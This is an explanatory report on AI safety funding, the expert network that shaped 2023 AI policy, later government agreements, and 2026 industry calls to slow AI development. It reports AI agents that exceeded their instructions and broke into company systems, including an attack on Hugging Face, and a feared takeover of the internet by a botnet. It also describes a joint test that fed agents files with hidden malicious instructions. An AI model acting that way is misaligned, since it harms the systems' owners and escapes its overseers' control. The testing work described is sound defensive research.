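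Another commenter replied that safety funding might do much less good after a crash, because AI would probably be improving more slowly and dangerous systems would be further away. That is a fair point about future systems, but the models already in use would still need testing, and labs short of cash might be tempted to do less of it.

### Whether funded groups still criticise

Several funded groups have criticised powerful people in the field. Transformer published its long attack on the insularity of AI safety even though Coefficient Giving is its main funder. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR, which studies Anthropic from the inside, questioned the methods of one of the company's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low. An industry body partly funded the trial of novices in biology, and the results still contradicted its planners' expectations.

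Funders also want different things. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws, off-switches and committees with a veto, all of which would restrict the labs. Many of Coefficient Giving's leading grantees want no single source to provide more than a minority of their money. Coefficient Giving has sometimes offered to match other donors' gifts dollar for dollar so that its grantees depend on it less, which it would have little reason to do if it wanted control.

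These examples show that grantees can criticise methods, companies and the field's social habits. None of the criticism challenges the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, which is these funders' main reason for giving. A stronger test would be whether a funder renewed the grant of a group that concluded, after careful work, that the danger was small. A funder could make this test possible by reserving part of its budget for competent people who doubt that AI poses this danger, and letting an outsider choose them.

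### One large funder or two

Some people in the field would rather have two organisations like Coefficient Giving than one of twice the size. If each funder has a 50% chance of seeing the value of a good but unusual project, a single funder would support half of such projects, while two that judge independently would support three-quarters between them. Grantees would also be safer, because a charity that lost one funder's support could ask the other.

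But independent funders also give bad projects more chances to get money. If each funder has a 10% chance of approving a harmful project by mistake, adding a second funder raises the chance that somebody pays for it from 10% to 19%. This is a serious drawback in AI safety, where a well-meant project could speed up dangerous research. Funders could reduce the risk by warning each other about particular dangers while still making their own decisions.

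Both calculations assume that the second funder would judge independently. The digest counts about 109 staff at the eleven funders, 70 of them at Coefficient Giving, so a new funder hiring quickly would probably recruit from there. If its staff then made the same decisions as their former colleagues, the chances would remain 50% and 10% despite the expense of a second organisation. Hiring people with experience of grants in other fields would take longer but make the new funder more independent.

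Coefficient Giving's defenders can reply that the field would not have existed without concentrated funding. The organization has worked on AI safety for about a decade, and for much of that time few others were willing to fund such work. Transformer notes that American federal agencies have had little interest in alignment research. Without one large funder in 2017, there would probably have been much less research, and it is unfair to blame the first donor for the absence of others.

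This defence explains how the concentration arose, but it is a weaker reason to keep it now that the field's expected funding is nearly $2 billion a year. The largest funder could give a fixed sum to other grantmakers and let them choose the grants. Lightcone Commons, a fund announced in 2026, is a small example of this approach. Moskovitz and Tallinn both contributed, and the fund uses a selection process developed at Tallinn's fund. Its expected grants for 2026 are about $20 million, or 1% of the field's expected annual funding.

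## How a small network put frontier AI risk on government agendas in 2023

At the start of 2023, few governments had plans for dealing with an AI system that might cause a catastrophe. By early November, 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration on AI risks, Britain had announced an AI safety institute, and the American president had ordered companies to report on their most powerful models. Some of the people who advised on these measures had worried about catastrophic AI risks for years, and many of them already knew one another.

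Political scientists would call this network an *epistemic community*, a group of recognised experts who share beliefs and methods and whose knowledge policymakers rely on. The term describes how a group gains influence, whether or not its beliefs are correct.

### Why officials turn to small groups of experts

Haas (1992) set out the theory of epistemic communities in *Introduction*, the opening article of a collection of case studies. Members of an epistemic community may come from different professions, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. The first two separate them from other groups.

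| | Shared beliefs about causes | No shared beliefs about causes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared values | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| No shared values | Academic disciplines and professions | Legislators and government agencies |

Economists as a whole are a profession, for example, but economists who follow Keynes and promote his policies could form an epistemic community. Haas also expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from a debate if new evidence undermines their beliefs about causes, whereas lobbyists, such as a whaling company, would continue.

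Officials need such experts most when a problem is new. A finance minister considering a tax rise knows roughly who will gain, who will lose and which of them vote for him. But when the problem is damage to the ozone layer, he may not know what would serve his country or even his own career. Haas thinks it often takes a shock to make officials notice how little they understand. Experts can then explain the problem's causes and its links to other problems, identify the country's interests and suggest policies. Ministers still choose the policy, but the experts may already have ruled out some of the options.

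Officials may also ask because they want support for a policy they have already chosen, or someone to blame if it fails.

Haas was studying influence, and he warns that what experts agree on is not necessarily true. He adds that the ties between members give them moral support for unpopular beliefs and discourage them from retracting them later. His father, the political scientist Ernst Haas, had said that epistemic communities accept outside tests of their beliefs. Peter Haas doubted that outsiders could always recognise or apply a community's tests, so he required only tests that members set for themselves, which can let them keep agreeing on a mistake for a long time.

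### Cross's conditions and Belfield's forecast

*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) collected the conditions under which such groups persuade governments from earlier studies. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reduced them to five and judged how well AI researchers met them. Belfield worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he was partly assessing his own colleagues.

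| Condition for influence | AI researchers in 2020 | What Belfield expected next |
|---|---|---|
| The issue is uncertain and politically important | Met | Less novelty, but the issue would stay complex |
| Experts can reach and understand decision-makers | Met, in companies and governments | Access would continue |
| There are respected data, and the goals fit existing norms | Mostly met, but data on autonomous weapons were lacking | More data |
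| Experts act at an early or technical stage | Met | Debates would settle, unless new AI abilities reopened them |
| Experts are credible and more united than their rivals | Met in some respects | Unclear |

Belfield thought the opportunity for influence might be shrinking, but he also predicted that technical breakthroughs would keep posing new policy problems. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the public and politicians suddenly wanted to know what AI might do next.

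Belfield's "AI community" was much wider than the network that advised governments in 2023. It included campaigners against autonomous weapons and the roughly 3,000 Google employees who signed a letter in 2018 opposing a Pentagon project, after which Google let the contract lapse. Belfield attributed such successes partly to a shortage of skilled staff, whom companies needed to keep. This gave staff leverage over their employers, but to influence governments they had to rely on their credibility.

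Cross hypothesises that the more united an epistemic community is, the more influence it will have. When recognised professionals speak with one voice, she writes, people often take it for the reasoned consensus of those best placed to know. By the formula for the effective number of opinions, advisers with closely correlated errors provide less information than advisers whose errors are mostly unrelated. But advisers with correlated errors will also disagree less often in front of the minister, so if Cross is right, they will probably have more influence.

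Other scholars doubt that knowledge matters so much. Cross reports their objections that members may be pursuing their own careers or their country's interests, that they have less access to leaders than the theory assumes, and that they win by building coalitions and bargaining, as other political actors do. These are useful rival explanations for what happened in 2023.

### The experts behind the 1972 missile treaty

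The classic example of useful influence by a few people comes from the Cold War. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) studies the American scientists and strategists who developed the idea of nuclear arms control. No country had fought a nuclear war against another nuclear power, so leaders depended on these experts' theories and models of how one might start.

The experts argued, counterintuitively, that two rival countries could both be safer if neither built large missile defences. A country that could shield itself from missiles might be tempted to strike first, and its rival, fearing this, might build more missiles or strike even earlier. The American government used the experts' ideas as the basis for negotiations, the ideas spread to the Soviet Union, and in 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty.

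The experts succeeded despite disagreeing about the causes of conflict. A reader's notes on the article, *Adler emergence of cooperation* (2008), quote Adler's description of two groups. One thought conflict came from clashing national interests, and the other thought weapons themselves caused tension. They had different long-term goals but accepted nearly all of each other's short-term recommendations. That made their advice stronger, because a flaw in one theory of war would not necessarily have refuted the other. According to the same notes, the experts also worked out how to verify an agreement and helped persuade Congress of its value.

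The experts had given arms control its original purpose, but they lost control of the result as later negotiators pursued other purposes. Cameron, a researcher at King's College London, describes how Thomas Schelling, one of the leading theorists, complained in 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks" since the early 1970s.

People worried about AI have studied this history as a model. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *The emergence of cooperation*, recommends Adler's article and says that the scientists and strategists he describes were in many ways similar to the effective altruism community. It concludes that experts can greatly influence powerful institutions "through strategic action". The post is good evidence that some members of the community hoped to shape policy in the same way, but it doesn't show that they succeeded.

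### Britain, from the white paper to Bletchley

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio and Elon Musk signed it, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. No leading lab paused. Two months later all three heads signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, which did not ask labs to do anything specific.

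A week after the March letter, the British government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no immediate law. Its priorities then changed quickly:

- In April it announced £100 million for a taskforce on the large models behind chatbots.
- In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
- In June he announced a summit on AI safety and chose Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor with a stake in Anthropic, had just published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI".
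- In November the summit met at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce became the institute now called UK AISI.

The taskforce's staff and advisers overlapped with the people already warning about AI. Bengio and Paul Christiano sat on its advisory board. David Krueger, who had first proposed a one-sentence statement on extinction, helped plan its research. Its first partners included Christiano's Alignment Research Center and the Center for AI Safety, which had published the statement. Jade Leung joined from OpenAI. An official who heard the same warning from an adviser, a partner organisation and a public statement could easily have taken them for three independent sources, when they were closer to one.

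The board also included the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser and a senior doctor. They were not obviously part of the network and could have objected.

The clearest documented example of the network's influence is a speech Sunak gave a week before the summit, in which he quoted the extinction statement in full. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had done the same in September. Both leaders therefore took their wording, and at least some of their concern, from the statement. Sunak also told his audience that some experts thought such a disaster would never happen, and that people did not need to lose sleep over it.

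The claim that Britain would have done much less without the network is an inference. Sunak had a political motive, since he wanted the country to be the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation. ChatGPT had also alarmed politicians who had had no contact with effective altruists. Hinton left Google in May to speak freely about the danger. He had not come up through the safety movement, so selection explains his opinion less well than it explains the opinions of people the movement had trained.

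Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March because of concerns about privacy and children. The comparison with Britain is rough, but it suggests that the shock of ChatGPT could push governments to act for quite different reasons. Advisers probably had more influence on which danger Britain worried about than on whether it worried at all.

### Fellows, think tanks and the American order

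President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was one of the longest ever issued. Among other things, it required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that probably no existing model had reached. They also had to report the results of safety tests and how they protected the model from theft.

In December, Politico reported that the think tank RAND had helped draft the order and had promoted provisions including the reporting requirements. Politico cited a recording of an internal RAND meeting and a researcher familiar with the drafting. A RAND spokesman confirmed that staff had taken part, and said that RAND's purpose was to share research with policymakers. RAND had received money that year from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny,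 and one of the staff involved, Jeff Alstott, had both worked in Biden's White House.

RAND's participation is well documented, but it is an inference that Open Philanthropy obtained the provisions through RAND. Matheny had worked on catastrophic risks long before that grant, and Open Philanthropy may have chosen RAND because it already agreed with him. White House officials could also have rejected the advice, and they had other influences, including the companies with which they had negotiated voluntary commitments in July. The Associated Press reported that Biden had become more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI.

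The network also reached government through policy fellowships, which pay experts to work in government offices for a limited time. These suit members of Congress, who have small budgets and few technical staff. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for fellows from the Horizon Institute for Public Service to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Horizon replied that the programme did not exist to advance particular policies.

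A fellow can decide which experts a senator meets and how a briefing describes the problem without any instruction from a funder. This influence is hard to detect from outside. Nobody has published a comparison of whether offices with and without fellows wrote different bills or invited different witnesses. Even that comparison might not show that fellows caused the differences, because senators who already worried about AI may have been keener to take one.

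The network had competitors. Politico later reported that technology companies, including Microsoft and Google, had helped pay through the American Association for the Advancement of Science for a separate group of AI fellows in the Senate. Companies also had lobbyists, and their executives could get meetings without help from a fellowship.

### How the network forms its beliefs

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community develops its ideas and keeps them together. Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy where the research began, lists four collaborators: Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang. Theirs was a qualitative study of the community's culture, and they looked at four activities:

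- web forums and career advice;
- forecasts about AI;
- research on AI safety;
- competitions that offer prizes for ideas.

They concluded that several overlapping groups, interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and threats to human survival, had become a single epistemic community in which recruiting people and producing knowledge strengthened each other. To show how, they imagine a computer science student who joins a club, reads the books it recommends, follows the forums, takes a job at a technology company for the good she can do there, and reads safety papers posted on the same forums. Nobody deceives her, but one community has shaped both her career and her sense of what counts as a good argument.

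Each activity can produce agreement in a different way. Career advice selects for people who find the danger convincing. Forum members see which arguments others praise. Forecasts about events decades away can't be proven wrong soon enough to hurt the forecaster's reputation. Competition judges, who usually belong to the community, decide which ideas are good.

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried, launched a competition to counter this, offering up to $1.5 million for arguments that substantially changed its views on AI. Few churches or political parties do anything similar. But the competition started from the fund's own beliefs, so entrants had to persuade the people they thought were wrong. FTX went bankrupt two months later.

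The study shows how the community could come to agree without good evidence, but it can't show that the community is wrong. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine rival communities in depth, including "AI ethics" researchers, who concentrate on harms that AI already causes and have their own conferences, funders and favourite texts. Without a comparison, the study can't show whether AI safety is more closed than other young fields.

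### Whether present harms lost out

One of the main complaints about the 2023 agenda was that governments neglected people whom AI was already harming, for example through biased hiring software or automated decisions about welfare. Just before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, including trade unions and digital rights groups, published a letter that called the event a missed opportunity and objected that the guest list favoured large technology companies over workers and communities.

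The other complaint was that the companies benefited. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* connects the culture that Ahmed and colleagues describe with the idea that AI is dangerous no matter what its users do, and is also a source of unimaginable benefits. A company that accepts this idea can present itself as both the expert on the threat and the supplier of the benefits. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), the researchers Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argue that a few wealthy industrialists also constrain what people can say in mainstream computer science publications.

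The complaint that warnings about extinction drew attention away from present harms fits Britain better than the United States. The Bletchley summit had only two days and spent most of them on the most advanced models, while Biden's order also covered discrimination, privacy, workers' rights and fraud. But testing the complaint fairly would require knowing what governments would have done without the warnings. Britain's white paper, published before the summit was announced, had offered little new protection against present harms, so ministers might have ignored both problems if nobody had warned them about extinction.

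The companies did gain access and prestige. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested to the Senate that the government should license powerful models. Critics pointed out that licences would burden small competitors more than OpenAI. But the labs did not support every safety rule, and in 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill on catastrophic risks.

The network's defenders reply that governments had few other people to ask. Hogarth reported that when he arrived in June 2023, his department had one full-time researcher working on the most advanced AI. Universities could not easily supply more. Transformer points out that less than a decade ago an academic could train a language model on a handful of processors, but companies had since made the main breakthroughs. People who understood the newest models and had thought about their dangers were therefore likely to come from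 a lab or a small group of charities.

Officials asked the same people because AI specialists were scarce, but that scarcity didn't make the specialists' opinions more independent. A taskforce could still have paid a statistician, an accident investigator or a sceptical computer scientist, none of whom were scarce, to look for weaknesses in the specialists' advice.

Defenders can also point out that by 2026 AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, which many people in 2023 would have called far-fetched. Other warnings have a weaker record. In July 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. Two years later, the trial of 153 novices found no such benefit in its main result, though it was too small to settle the question.

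Neither result settles whether AI could cause human extinction. The cyber incidents do show that the network was not simply repeating a story, because its members had predicted, before any capable AI agents existed, that agents would exceed their instructions. By Goldman's test, such a prediction adds weight because it could have been wrong.

Finally, the defenders reply that paying for a view does not make it false. This is correct, and it applies equally to critics, many of whom also depend on foundations. When people who agree share a donor, their opinions should be counted as fewer independent ones, but the evidence behind those opinions is no weaker.

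### What the later setbacks show

In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes and would have let the state sue them for serious harm. The Center for AI Safety's political arm had co-sponsored the bill. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and a month later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

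The California bill, SB 1047, fits a pattern found in a study of European acid rain policy. The study, as summarised by Cross, concluded that experts have most influence early on, while existing policies are unclear and nobody yet knows what a change would cost. The promises made in 2023 were voluntary or mainly concerned testing and reporting. SB 1047 would have imposed legal duties on particular companies, which could estimate the cost and hire lobbyists, and by then experts were one interest among several.

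Trump's decision shows that advisers have influence only while somebody in office wants their advice, and a new president can choose different ones. Trump's advisers came partly from venture capital, where people also know one another and share beliefs about technology. Officials who dislike one epistemic community may replace it with another whose opinions are no more independent.

These defeats count against the claim that the network had captured governments, since a group with real control would not have lost so much in sixteen months. They also show why founding an institution can matter more than winning an argument. Haas expected experts to keep their influence longest where they gained positions inside government, and UK AISI survived a change of ruling party and of its own name. It still decides which dangers to test for, long after most ministers from 2023 have left office.

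A political defeat is weak evidence that an argument was unsound. Neither Sunak nor California's governor settled whether the danger was real, so members of the network can reasonably keep their beliefs after a veto. By Haas's standard, evidence against those beliefs should make them withdraw, so outsiders need a way to produce it.

### Opening the network's claims to outsiders

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes eight rules for researchers who claim to make AI safer. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, publish results that contradict them, disclose who funded the work and keep a list of what they do not know. For any major safety claim, they would commission at least one independent team to try to refute it. Critics' reports would appear alongside the paper.

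Navaie would let researchers withhold dangerous or commercially secret details if they listed what they had left out, explained why, offered some way to get access and said when they would reconsider. Outsiders would then at least know what was missing.

Navaie looked at ten alignment papers to find out how much of this already happens. Nine seriously discussed their own limitations or remaining risks, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The sample is very small, and Navaie judged every paper himself. Even if one in ten papers across the field cited such a check, a sample of ten would contain none about 35% of the time. The result is good evidence that the practice is uncommon, but it can't show that it is absent. A larger study with a second judge is under way.

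A lab that followed the rules by publishing its failures and paying for hostile replications might look less safe than rivals that did neither. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem and designed a scoring system that conferences, funders and labs could use. A large funder could solve much of the problem by making the rules a condition of its grants, but that would give it even more influence over how the field works.

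Research papers were only a small part of what reached ministers in 2023. Ministers heard mostly statements, private briefings and forecasts, which Navaie's rules do not directly cover. Advisers could follow a similar rule with little effort by stating in each briefing which claims somebody outside the network had checked, what finding would change their advice, and which well-informed critic the minister should hear next.

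## What governments have agreed and disputed since 2025

In February 2025 governments met in Paris for the third summit in the series begun at Bletchley. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, India and the European Union, signed a declaration calling for inclusive, ethical and safe AI. The United States and Britain declined to sign, for different reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, had warned the meeting that too much regulation could kill a new industry. The British government complained that the text was vague about how the world should govern AI and paid too little attention to national security.

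The British and American governments then removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. The renamed British institute would focus on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons rather than on bias and free speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Both institutes continued to test models for much the same dangers as before.

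### Four governments on four questions

The table compares public positions, which may differ from what officials believe in private.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is very capable AI near? | No official date | Fast progress, no date | The Commission's president expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026 | No official date |
| Which risks come first? | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Security threats, loss of control | The same dangers, plus manipulation and people's rights | Loss of human control, security, harmful content |
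| Should rules bind? | Not at federal level so far | Promised, but not introduced | Yes | Yes at home, with a central role for the UN abroad |
| Is there a race to win? | Yes | Yes, mainly an economic one | Yes, to catch up | Officially prefers cooperation, but competes hard |

The governments agree most about the dangers of AI. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that American officials expect to discuss two dangers with China: uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. The EU and Britain worry about all of these too.

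Governments differ most on rules. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. China has required a security assessment for many public chatbots since 2023. Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but its government had not introduced a bill to do so by September 2026.

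Officials do not seem to share a view on AI timelines. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen said that the Commission had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. When a researcher asked for the basis of her claim, the material the Commission cited included statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, so her forecast added little to what the companies had already said. In August 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off had been wrong.

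### The White House accord and the talks with China

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The one-page text calls for each company to have controls on its models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that reads both sets of findings.

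The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, although Trump called it "morally binding". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord appoints no common auditor and sets no single way of testing, but the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. If the six companies each choose their own auditor and testing method, they could learn a good deal from comparing results. But the regular meetings may lead them to adopt the same method before anyone knows whether it is the best one.

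An executive order issued the same day directed the government to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days. The new term covers existing AI technology, so its adoption is not evidence that the administration thinks machines will soon surpass people.

A few days earlier, Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Washington to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Trump said Xi seemed to like the new name. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and its spokesman kept calling the talks an "artificial intelligence" dialogue.

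The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports speeches in which Xi asked for AI to stay under human control and Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That promise is narrow, because a person who approves a machine's recommendations without reading them is still involved.

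The incident channel may carry few reports at first. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would need domestic systems that require large companies to report serious incidents, and then a common threshold for telling the other side. The accord does not require companies to report incidents. Google waited more than six weeks to publicly acknowledge that its model had entered three companies' systems, and during that time the American officials running such a channel could have been as uninformed as the public.

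These agreements are still evidence of a shared assumption. Two governments that distrust each other and disagree about regulation both expect AI agents to cause accidents serious enough to need a warning system. Neither is likely to have adopted that belief to please the other. But both had read about the same break-ins by OpenAI agents, so their agreement is based partly on one set of incidents.

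### What the institutes still do together

Technical cooperation has outlasted much of the political agreement. Governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, and the American, British and Singaporean institutes led its first joint test. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members changed the network's mandate and dropped "safety" from its name, calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*).

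Two more joint tests followed in 2025, one in February on whether models obey safety rules in different languages and one in July on AI agents. The same nine members took part in both: Singapore, Japan, Britain, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the EU. Neither *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, nor the report on the July test lists an American body, and China is not a member.

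*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the July test in unusual detail. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led the part on cyberattacks. In Singapore's part, two AI models acted as agents and received tasks in nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. Some were innocent but required the agent to read a file containing a hidden malicious instruction. Others were vague enough that a careless agent might send a password to the wrong person. Two other models, and then people, judged from the same records whether each agent had behaved safely.

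The tasks came mostly from public benchmarks. The table adds up the numbers that Seah and colleagues give for each source and lists the main groups behind each one.

| Source of tasks | Tasks | Who built it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 32 | Gray Swan, UK AISI and academics |
| Agent Safety Bench | 31 | Tsinghua University, Beijing |
| InjecAgent | 25 | University of Illinois |
| ToolEmu | 25 | University of Toronto and others |
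| BrowserART | 18 | Scale AI, Gray Swan and academics |
| AgentDojo | 13 | ETH Zurich and others |
| New tasks | 10 | Kenya |
| HarmBench | 4 | Center for AI Safety and academics |

Only Kenya's ten tasks, out of 158, were new. About a third came at least partly from UK AISI, Gray Swan, Scale AI or the Center for AI Safety, which also supply tests, data or warnings elsewhere in the field. A fifth came from a Chinese university, so researchers on both sides of the political divide already use one another's tests. If a developer had trained its model on these public benchmarks, all nine members could have overestimated how safely it behaves.

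The nine members also ran far fewer than nine tests. Singapore carried out the main runs on fraud and leaks with its own software, Moonshot, and sent the other members a guide to marking the results. France and South Korea added variations. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

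The marking was not fully independent either, because the people who checked the agents' records could consult the AI judges' verdicts. A checker who is unsure about a case may go along with the AI verdict, which would make the AI judges look more accurate than they are. The network could test for this by hiding the verdicts from half the checkers.

The members set out to improve testing methods, and Seah and colleagues warn that the models' scores were not the main point. The nine institutes need a common procedure to learn why their results differ. The native speakers who checked the translations and the output could also catch faults that an English-speaking team would miss. The joint tests are good evidence about how to test an agent, but they would be weak evidence that a particular model was safe, even with nine governments involved.

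Most of the institutes' other testing is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it depends on the same tools and firms. METR runs its tasks on software that UK AISI developed, and Irregular, the contractor behind the 2026 cyber incidents, also designs tests for governments. Bessent expects the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). This could improve both countries' tests but also make them more alike, so each would benefit from keeping some tests that it does not share.

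### The race as a premise

Many of these positions depend on the belief that if one developer or country slows down, its rivals will not. In its first safety policies, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped that promise. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. It commits the company to following the stricter industry-wide recommendations only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

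Anthropic reasons that total risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened. An executive said that it made no sense to make such promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

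An example with invented numbers shows what this reasoning depends on. Two labs each choose whether to slow down or race, and the table gives the value of each outcome to the lab making the choice.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This lab slows | 4 | 0 |
| This lab races | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival slows, slowing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so slowing is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. Two labs that are each 60% sure the other will slow will both race and get 2, although both would have got 4 by slowing. An outside evaluator in each building could change this result by telling each lab what the other is doing. But if racing while the rival slows were worth 5, perhaps because the winner takes the whole market, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Labs would then slow down only if somebody could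 punish those that broke the agreement.

The belief that everyone will race, unlike a false belief about biology or timelines, can become true because labs act on it. Each lab speeds up because it expects the others to, and each can then cite the others' speed as proof that it was right. Reports from four labs that they are in a race are therefore poor evidence that they could not have agreed to slow down.

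The race between countries is circular in the same way. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that democracies must lead in AI, and that they had a large advantage in computing power, partly because of American export controls on chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that a general worry about misuse of advanced AI in 2021 and 2022 turned into a worry about China in particular, and that the advantages China would gain by developing it first remained unspecified. A Chinese official could reasonably take the export controls, which began in October 2022, as proof that the United States was racing, and spend more on domestic chips in response.

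Chinese companies release strong models, so some of the competition is real whatever anyone believes. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. The further claim that whoever first reaches some level of ability will keep a decisive lead is an untested forecast. The Shenzhen meeting took place amid new friction over American chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Both governments were therefore discussing shared dangers and acting on the premise that they are in a race in the same week.

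### The calls to slow down in September 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control it, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately set the pace of AI progress.

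On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a group just as misaligned but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

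He proposed three steps: evaluators with employee-level access inside each company, common standards and limits on pace among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. This fits its February policy, because the steps that would slow it down still depend on others.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk both backed Amodei the same day (Day, 2026, *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*). Altman promised that OpenAI would also take in evaluators, and said that pacing had been a major subject inside the company for weeks. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new abilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Holding back releases is a much weaker idea than Amodei's, since the Hugging Face attack came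 from models that OpenAI was testing internally.

Three days later Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that each lab already has good reason to move at a safe speed because nobody wants an agent that ignores instructions and companies are liable for harm. Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months without asking anyone else to wait (Mathur 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). In August he had written that delaying American models by even a month could endanger the country's lead, according to Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*.

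Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November, said on the same day that a company should stop if its product is unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He regards safety as a matter for engineers, not lawmakers. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

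Meta's delay is a fair counterexample to the claim that no company can risk slowing down alone. Zuckerberg's argument about customers is weaker. Hugging Face was not the customer instructing the agents, and a buyer may be satisfied with an agent that does its job by damaging somebody else's computers. Liability protects outsiders, but only up to what a company can pay, and the disasters Amodei fears would cost far more.

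### Evidence, interest or imitation

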